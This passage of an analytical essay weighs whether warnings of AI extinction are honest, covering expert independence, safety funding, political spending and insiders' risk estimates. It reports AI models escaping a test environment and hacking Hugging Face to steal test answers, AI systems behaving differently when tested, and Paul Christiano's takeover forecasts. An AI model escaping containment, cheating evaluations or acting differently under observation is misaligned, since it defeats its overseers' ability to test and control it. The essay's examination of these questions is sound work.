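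The year 2000 bug was much easier to check. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, which made their warnings fair. No such test supported predictions that civilisation would collapse on New Year's Day. Very little went wrong, partly because companies and governments had spent vast sums on repairs. But some countries that had done much less also avoided serious problems, which suggests that the more dramatic warnings were inflated.

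Researchers can test existing AI systems, as engineers tested computers before 2000, but the claim that a future system will kill everyone depends on forecasts and theory, as predictions of nuclear winter did. An honest campaigner would tell the audience whether each claim is based on testing or on forecasts and theory.

### Concern outside the movement

Defenders also argue that the warnings no longer come mainly from effective altruists. This strengthens their case more if the newcomers reached their views independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not, and a listener initially puts the chance that it is real at 10 per cent. One expert's alarm should raise the listener's estimate to 25 per cent. A second expert who has examined the question independently should raise it to 50 per cent, but one who repeats the first should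 leave it at 25.

Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are nearly independent of the campaigners. When he left Google in 2023, he said that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He was reacting, at least in part, to progress in the field he had helped to create. Yoshua Bengio has closer contact with the campaigners, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consulted him about its pause letter, but they played no part in building his scientific reputation.

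Both scientists accepted an argument for AI risk that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made years earlier. But an expert who examines someone else's argument still provides some evidence by accepting or rejecting it. *Why They Disagree* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, instead thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep such risks manageable.

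In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees, many of whom build the technology, joined the warnings by signing the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work. The letter does not mention extinction or call for an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said he had talked to many signers and "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

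The signers also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." According to The Decoder, his colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. So the letter is good evidence that people inside the industry worry about losing control of AI, but weaker evidence that they expect extinction.

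It was also an organised effort. Reuters reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures from Anthropic add little evidence that the effort was independent of effective altruism, because effective altruists were closely involved in the company's early years.

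But recent events had given the signers their own reasons to worry. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that the two models that escaped from its closed test environment had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training. No campaigner had to persuade him that this was serious. Still, years of advocacy may have influenced people to see the breach as an early sign that AI might escape control instead of an ordinary security failure.

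In Britain, it is unusually easy to trace how warnings from AI company insiders reached the prime minister. When MPs questioned Andy Burnham in September after Hubinger's warning, he said AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Burnham said openly that his intervention had come partly from such conversations, and that people in the laboratories had told him the government needed to act.

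His other main source was the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Burnham quoted from the institute's letter to him in a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Its experts believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The passages Burnham read out were about loss of control and possible harm, and did not mention extinction.

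The institute's judgement is more independent than Amodei's, because it has no product to sell. But it relies on companies for access to their newest models, and the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld one. Rishi Sunak founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, when Downing Street was already discussing existential risk, so earlier campaigns may have contributed to its creation.

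Burnham also had his own reasons for concern, and told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is direct evidence of a present danger, but it does little to show whether AI could destroy humanity.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. 青原 warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

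This warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power and water systems, autonomous weapons, and poor countries' lack of computing power. 青原 concludes that no country can manage such risks alone and criticises export controls, so the argument suits China's diplomatic aims. The China specialist Matt Sheehan calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that it may be only the journal's view and notes that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown.

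American warnings may have influenced the essay, but they probably don't fully explain it. The warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China two months earlier, but policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

A Chinese party journal, a British prime minister and Meta's chief AI scientist, who signed the July letter, are unlikely to all serve effective altruism's interests. But the people behind these warnings have heard many of the same arguments and reacted to some of the same events, so the warnings are not fully independent evidence.

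### How bluntly to speak

People who agree that the danger is serious often disagree about how to describe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares prefer to be blunt. They are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, so the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, honestly reports their view, and milder language would misrepresent it. ControlAI is also blunt in its campaign to ban superintelligence. Bluntness has a practical advantage too, because politicians can easily put off dealing with a danger that sounds remote or that voters never mention.

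The same words would be dishonest from someone less certain. Abi Olvera thinks many alarmed advocates exaggerate their certainty, and writes that this "doesn't feel grounded or honest" to much of the AI safety field. She describes people who think extinction more likely than not as a loud minority whose views outsiders mistake for the whole field's. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found the book and its arguments disappointing. When Olvera asks her acquaintances in AI safety about "doom", they tend to give qualified answers about particular dangers, such as biological weapons or attacks on power grids. Her acquaintances may not be typical, but her account shows that people in the field do not all share the alarm about extinction.

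Other advocates prefer to state a probability or, as the Seismic Foundation recommends, to begin with nearer harms. The July letter from AI company employees was also milder than some of its supporters' views. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said he would have been more explicit about existential risk. Yet he called the letter "masterfully worded", partly because it did not set out the full scope of the threat. He thought a stronger text would have attracted fewer signatures. The organisers also published personal comments in which signers could be franker, so they were not hiding fears about humanity's survival. But someone who read only the request to the government would not learn that some signers had those fears.

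Defenders have suggested several standards for an honest warning. Olvera's complaint implies the simplest: speakers should sound only as certain as they are. The AI Security Institute did this when it told Burnham what it believed and how unsure it was. Price wants national academies and scientific journals to remind both sides that the consequences of a mistake matter. He also asks decision-makers to ignore attacks on a speaker's character unless they bear on the speaker's credibility. That should apply equally to people who call campaigners cultists and to campaigners who call every sceptic an industry shill.

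A speaker who warns of extinction should also explain why they expect AI to become powerful enough to cause it and why people would be unable to stop it. *Why They Disagree*, which used AI to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, so repeating that it would be terrible does little to settle their dispute. The paper also found that 76 per cent of conclusions, across all the topics in the interviews, rested on at least one unstated assumption.

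Someone can believe a company's account of a danger and still reject the policy it wants. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, advises people to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with China.

Burnham's proposed principles would also require the companies to tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, report incidents quickly, and let independent experts check how they manage the risks. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some secrecy may be necessary for security, but a company that asks the public to trust its warnings makes both the warnings and its safety work harder to judge when it withholds the evidence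 behind that work.

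## Who pays for the message and whether the audience is told

People who say that money created the fear of AI usually point to a very large total. In 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted about half a billion dollars behind the movement's work on existential risk from AI. She later raised that figure in a post on X, which was copied to the web page *Test Information Space*. Two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so she put the true totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks cited her research in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. By October 2026 her total had reached $2.879 billion.

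### What the $2.879 billion contains

| Part of the total | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $2.034 billion | Past grants, and over $1 billion that it expected to commit in 2026 |
| FLI and its network | $486.2 million | Some transfers that nobody has shown to be spent |
| Smaller parts | About $359 million | Other funders and organisations |

The total mixes past grants, transfers and forecasts, which cannot sensibly be added together. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a foundation, the foundation passes $4 million of it to a charity, and the charity expects to spend $2 million of that next year. Adding the three figures gives $16 million, but the donor gave only $10 million and the charity has not yet spent anything.

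The funder's forecast for 2026 makes the most difference to Weiss-Blatt's total, which falls below $1.9 billion without it. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations to work on the problem) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

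The forecast was realistic, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. But a commitment can cover several years. The research group Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years, and the safety laboratory Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years.

Weiss-Blatt's figures for FLI are also hard to reconcile. The earlier one was $665 million, but the later one, which covers the institute and its whole network, is $486.2 million. An organisation's spending to date can't go down, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them was a mistake.

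The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives larger totals. It says that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's report of these figures deceptive. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in total, much of it for global health and animal welfare, so the network's $5.9 billion probably includes spending on causes unrelated to AI.

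### How much pays for persuasion

The published grants allow a rough estimate of how much money goes to research and how much to public communication. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation that will study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. With the grants to Redwood and Epoch, and $10 million for an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety, the total is at least $308 million. It is about $240 million without Epoch, which uses part of its grant to publish data for general readers.

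Identifiable spending on communication is much smaller. It includes FLI's $8 million advertising campaign, about $1.2 million a year for its video programme, and a $500,000 grant to Tristan Harris's Center for Humane Technology. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, recommended $999,000 for a journalism fellowship and $288,000 for a centre that connects reporters with experts. Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism — General Support* (2026) records another $816,000 for AI journalism in 2024. A grant list in Longterm Wiki's *Lee Foster — LLM Misuse Database* includes $3 million in 2022 for short videos by the science channel Kurzgesagt, which may have had little to do with AI. These sums come to just under $15 million.

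That figure is a minimum, because it leaves out ControlAI's payments to video creators and other spending without a published figure. Even if the true amount were ten times as high, it would be about $150 million, or 8 per cent of the $1.9 billion left after excluding the forecast. The factor of ten is a guess that favours the critics.

The estimate also leaves out money spent persuading officials and academics. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Counting this as persuasion would make the estimate much higher. But Sacks was explaining why the public distrusts AI, and most of that money was not aimed at the public.

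Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Singularity Institute who now works for Coefficient Giving, has argued on the EA Forum that public argument is only a small part of the work needed. He credits most concrete progress to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, for example on export controls for AI chips. His account fits the pattern of the grants, although he has an interest in defending them.

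Some groups do ask donors to pay for persuasion. On their fundraising page, two linked nonprofits, AIGSI and AISGF, seek money for "automated x-risk-pilling", in which a chatbot argues that AI might kill everyone. The groups record which arguments work best on which kinds of people, and plan to reach more people through targeted advertising. They describe the chatbot's arguments as valid and rigorous. They report that users moved, on average, nearly halfway towards "completely changed my mind". That average comes from users who finished a conversation and answered a question about it, and they are probably easier to convince than most people.

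A small share of the money can still have a large effect on what the public hears. One paid video brought ControlAI about 200 times as many views as everything on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. Research on AI systems costs far more than a video and reaches far fewer people.

### Company money and GiveWell's billion

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November 2026, about 28 times Weiss-Blatt's total. The company also needs that money to build and run its products, so it would be absurd to call all of it propaganda for AI. The same reasoning applies to a funder that pays for laboratories and researchers. A fair comparison would set the campaigners' spending on messages against the companies' advertising, lobbying and political donations.

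Coefficient Giving, which critics describe as the centre of a fear campaign, also funds charities recommended by GiveWell. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to them for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that this will nearly double everything it had committed to those charities over the previous decade. Based on GiveWell's estimates, Coefficient Giving believes the earlier money saved more than 100,000 lives. Recent grants have paid for vaccinations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and for antibiotics that lower the death rate among infants in Burkina Faso.

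The gift is very large even for GiveWell, which made $418 million in grants in 2025. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its researchers have lowered the cost-effectiveness they require of a programme from eight times their benchmark to six, because they expect to have more money.

In 2026 the movement's largest funder planned to spend about as much on the health of poor people as on AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that its charity work is a front for recruiting people to the AI cause, since a front would not require $1 billion a year. But the health spending doesn't show that the funder's AI grants are wise or that the messages they pay for are honest.

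The two kinds of giving are also connected, because money for bed nets depends partly on the funder's beliefs about AI. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a "one-off surge" and bases it mainly on money it expects later from "extremely volatile assets". A secondary reason is that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so rich that poor countries need less aid.

Some members of the movement thought the gift was too large. On a forum, Eric Dalva called it a bad decision because he expected donations to AI safety, biosecurity and several other causes to do more good over ten years. Another user replied that the funder had far more money to give away than before, partly because Dustin Moskovitz's investments had grown, so the gift would probably not reduce funding for the other causes.

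The forecasts are uncertain. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But the planned $1 billion for GiveWell's charities, more than $1 billion for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity already exceed that total, before counting any grants for animals. Either the plans grew after he spoke or the funder counts money promised differently from money paid.

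### Whether funding shaped what people believe

The worry about AI came before the large grants. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history by Campos and Schiff, reports that the early institutes started with modest sums from a small group of private donors. Open Philanthropy's AI programme began around 2016, about ten years after Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had turned to the danger, and the programme had given $330 million by 2023.

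Money can still spread an idea that it did not create. Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how much the grants mattered, because they paid for training, conferences, fellowships, academic research and many new organisations. The grants also let one funder express its own strategic preferences throughout the field. If a funder hires and supports people who already fear AI, there will soon be many more professionals who fear it, even if nobody has changed their opinion for money.

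*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's grants and publications, found that funding and research rarely coincided. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, the study of laws and institutions for AI, the money came before the publications. That supports a limited version of the critics' claim for the part of the field closest to politics. The analysis also found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, so researchers became less dependent on one donor. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion may have changed that balance since.

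The best-known complaint about pressure on critics comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers who worked on existential risk. In late 2021 they published a paper arguing that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method and should be more democratic. The published version was their 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed the paper. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the process.

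By Cremer's account, some reviewers said that the community welcomed criticism and then tried to stop the paper. The reviewers who identified most with effective altruism reacted most negatively. Senior scholars said in private that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding. Cremer did not know whether this fear was justified, but argued that a field is not free if people in it have this fear. She wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and pay for critical work.

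William MacAskill replied that he was sorry Cremer and Kemp had lost time and worried about funding, and invited people to ask him for money to criticise effective altruism or longtermism. The offer was generous, but a critic who accepted it would still depend on the movement's money. Other members of the movement thanked Cremer and Kemp, some of them privately because they would not have dared to write the paper themselves.

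This account is one side's description of private conversations, and it does not show that any funder punished a critic. But researchers who need grants can censor themselves without being told to. Biosecurity researchers who talked to Politico in 2023 asked for anonymity for the same reason. Self-censorship can make agreement within the field look stronger than it is, so agreement among a hundred researchers with the same funder is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent ones.

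AI safety has long had few large donors. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* ranks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, as the field's second-largest funder, after Open Philanthropy. The fund had given about $53 million since 2019, less than a sixth of Open Philanthropy's total. An organisation that offends both may have few other funders to approach.

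Berger joined more than a decade ago to work on global health and was somewhat sceptical of the interest in AI, so he did not adopt the funder's beliefs at once. He told Smith that the early bets on AI now "look quite prescient". We can't tell from his own account whether he was responding to events or had absorbed his colleagues' views over ten years.

### Money from the companies under scrutiny

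Much future funding may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion annually. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026) presents such money as a coming windfall for effective altruism, which it says asks Americans to care less about America. But not all the owners have decided where to give, and Anthropic had not yet listed its shares when these estimates appeared.

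TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a different danger. If future grants come from AI fortunes, a fall in AI share prices would reduce the money for checking AI systems, possibly just as the need for checks grew. Coefficient Giving funds the nonprofit, Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Berger insists that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He accepts that companies should not regulate themselves, and defends philanthropy as a way to build expertise before governments are ready.

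People in the field know about the risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how badly funders would suffer if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI. A commenter on the draft suggested that the loss might matter less because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

Campaigners who depend on AI fortunes have more reason to soften their criticism of AI companies than to spread panic, as do the charities that hope for gifts of Anthropic shares.

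### What the audience can find out

Viewers need different information from researchers who study the movement. When ControlAI sponsors an episode of SciShow, viewers can learn from a label that it paid and treat the episode with more caution. The label does not show who finances ControlAI or what it wants from governments. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, has openly described paying creators as a way to close a "massive awareness gap", but he said this in an interview that someone watching a science video is unlikely to have read.

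The movement's funders publish a lot about their grants for anyone who looks. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that each fund's database lists the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. The organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells grantees that basic information about every grant goes online by default. A typical page from Open Philanthropy listed $5,423,018 for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, $2,320,000 for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, and $20,000 for prizes at a programming competition.

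Others have made grant records easier to search. Effective Altruism Funds, which makes smaller grants, announced in *EA Funds has a public grants database* that it would list recipients, sums and project summaries to increase accountability. A volunteer then built the *EA Grants Database*, which combines the published grants of several funders. Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals also came from public data, and critics like her can add up the movement's money largely because the donors disclose so much of it.

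The disclosure has gaps. Coefficient Giving may withhold a grant if publicity could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal setting. It says such cases are rare, but outsiders have the most reason to want this information when the work is political. A user who replied to Dalva said that the funder used to publish an overview of the year's giving but now shows only selected grants. That may exaggerate the change, but it would be hard to check from an incomplete list.

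Some organisations, such as the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, do not name their donors. If the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had accepted the script that a lobbying firm sent her, her viewers could not have learned from any grant database who was paying.

Journalism raises a similar problem. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Coefficient Giving, pays the salaries of reporters it places in newsrooms. The Dossier's hostile article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* names NBC News, Bloomberg, *Time* and The Guardian among the outlets and accuses the programme of buying frightening coverage. The grant is on the public record, but readers of a Tarbell fellow's article would need to see the connection beside it. Editors could answer much of the complaint by naming Tarbell and its main funders there.

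### The opponents' money

The same questions apply to the people who attack the warnings. At the end of March 2026, Innovation Council Action announced that it had $100 million to promote President Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs the group, and Sacks welcomed its creation. It is a 501(c)(4), a kind of American nonprofit that may campaign on political issues without naming its donors. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that flopped, so the group may have exaggerated its budget.

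Model Republic's September 2026 study of more than 10,000 social media posts found Innovation Council Action at the centre of the backlash against AI safety advocates. A group can be central because other people repeat its posts, whether or not it pays them. The study is therefore better evidence that the backlash was organised than that the people who joined it were insincere. The same is true of evidence that effective altruists organised the warnings of AI catastrophe.

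Model Republic's earlier investigations came closer to showing payment. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) describes suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop companies from sending advanced AI chips to China. The influencers posted within 27 hours of one another, and two made the same typing error. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes the same pattern in February, against a Florida bill on data centres. Shared errors make it very unlikely that the posts were written independently. They don't prove that anyone was paid, though Johnston thinks a public relations firm probably arranged the first campaign.

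If he is right, the influencers' followers thought they were reading personal opinions and had no label to warn them.

Model Republic also has a side. It belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors technology companies and aims to "counter corporate propaganda". Readers need to know who funds it, just as they need to know who funds Innovation Council Action. A watchdog with money from AI safety funders would have an incentive to investigate one camp more closely than the other, although that incentive would not make a shared typing error any less real.

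Opponents of the AI industry can also overstate what they have found. In the headline of *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, The Tech Oversight Project accuses a super PAC of paying for fake accounts that called for violence. In the text, it makes the weaker claim that the accounts are tied to people connected to the super PAC.

### Election spending in 2026

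That super PAC, Leading the Future, set out to discourage regulation of AI. Its early donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The table shows what it and several other groups had reported by mid-October 2026, shortly before the congressional elections.

| Group | Position | Known backers | Money reported |
|---|---|---|---|
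| Leading the Future | Against strict regulation | Andreessen Horowitz, Conway, Brockman | Over $100 million at launch; $28.4 million spent |
| Innovation Council Action | For Trump's AI agenda | Need not be public | $100 million claimed |
| Guardrails Alliance | For regulation | Technology workers | $11.7 million raised |
| Public First | For regulation | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | $20 million from Anthropic; $1 million from Amodei |

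Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had together spent $48 million on candidates of both parties. That is about 1.7 times as much as Leading the Future had spent. The comparison is rough because the $48 million covers many groups and donors, while the Leading the Future figure covers one super PAC and its affiliates. Curi had exclusive access to the analysis behind the $48 million figure but does not say who prepared it.

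Pledges are a poor measure of spending, as Leading the Future's finances show. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group began with more than $100 million, had spent $28.4 million, and had just over $20 million left. The money spent and the money left add up to less than half of the original amount, so much of it had probably never arrived. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

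Hashim and Irwin conclude that voters want regulation so strongly that no amount of political money could overcome it. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so their conclusion is worth checking against other sources. But the spending figures come largely from official filings, and the spending did not bring an easy victory. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who favoured regulation. He lost, but the man who beat him later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

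Some donors gave to the safety side in response to the industry's fundraising. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money. He feared that politicians would stay silent to avoid becoming its next target. AI companies also funded both sides, since Anthropic had paid for much of Public First's work. According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Amodei added $1 million of his own.

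American law requires super PACs to report their donors, so a determined voter can trace much of this money. But most voters see only an advertisement and the name of the group that paid for it. Leading the Future, Guardrails Alliance and Public First all chose names that do not mention AI.

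## Whether the evidence supports the warnings and the speakers believe them

People can know who paid for a warning without knowing whether the speaker believes it or whether the belief is reasonable. Both matter under the account of manipulation as trickery, in which speakers are manipulative if they try to make people more frightened or more certain than the speakers themselves think is justified.

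A speaker is sincere if they are as confident as they sound. Whether that confidence is reasonable depends on calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, so outsiders can only compare a speaker's figure with the available evidence and with the estimates of other informed people, some of whom have a track record on smaller questions.

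### What insiders say in public and in private

On September 8, 2026, hours after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, the leader of another Anthropic safety team, who wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

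Hubinger gave a probability, a time frame and an unflattering fact about his employer, which is more than most warnings contain. He also called the risk from existing models "low". But GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how AI might wipe people out. This makes his probability hard for others to check, though it has no bearing on his sincerity.

Coxon wrote in his posts that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect the opposite. Coxon wanted people to believe him, so his word alone is weak evidence. But Axios's reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, and found them "increasingly spooked".

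In November, Mills (2026) described the mood in more detail in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted stricter safety requirements, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

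Anonymous sources gain no fame from such complaints, and saying that a company cannot release its best product does little to promote its shares. But people who agree to discuss safety with a reporter are probably more worried than colleagues who don't. Mills therefore gives good evidence that some staff at both companies are seriously afraid, but doesn't show what share of them are.

Early writings are useful evidence of what the speakers believe because they wrote them before they had much to sell. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a post that Westover's *AI xrisk* dates to February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched. Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation has been fairly steady. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation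 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a figure of 10 to 25 per cent, and in 2025 he told Axios that it was 25 per cent.

Some people have also made sacrifices for their views. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested, and Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google.

Altman and Amodei went on building AI, but this doesn't show much about whether they believe their warnings. Someone who expects rivals to build dangerous AI anyway can consistently join them in the hope of doing it more safely. That reasoning is also very convenient for a person who wants to run an AI company. Even if Altman and Amodei are sincere and many colleagues share their belief, it could still be false.

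### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback that made modern chatbots possible, and he used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

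Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that he saw a "high risk" of AI taking over within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if nobody died, he said, people would no longer govern themselves.

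Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his estimate for the following year alone. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year. The 10% and one-in-three estimates are consistent if he thinks such a system would have about a 30% chance of taking over, because 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1.

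He also gave reasons, saying that AI systems can already recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He told Patel that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another.

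His most quoted line was that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This roughly follows from his other figures, though it sounds exaggerated. If the chance of a takeover is 50 per cent and half of all people would die in one, each person has a 25 per cent chance of dying that way. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, and would account for fewer if AI killed many people before they developed it. The assumption that half would die is the weak point, since Christiano said only "many".

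Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than the words he quotes from the lecture, because the most likely cause of death can still be fairly unlikely. The subtitle also leaves out the conditions Christiano stated.

His alarm predates his board seat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) had already listed his estimate of the probability of catastrophe as 46 per cent. Few people would advertise a company by saying that its industry may soon lose control of its products. It is harder to say whether other experts, looking at much the same evidence, give estimates close to his.

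### What researchers and forecasters expect

Most of them do not. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed them between May 19 and June 10 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the experts' median answers.

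| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2050 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 2100 | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how fast AI will improve. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a catastrophe could happen.

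The experts' figures for extinction would have to be even lower, since killing everyone is harder than killing a tenth of humanity. These figures cannot be compared directly with Christiano's, because his definition of a takeover includes outcomes in which most people survive.

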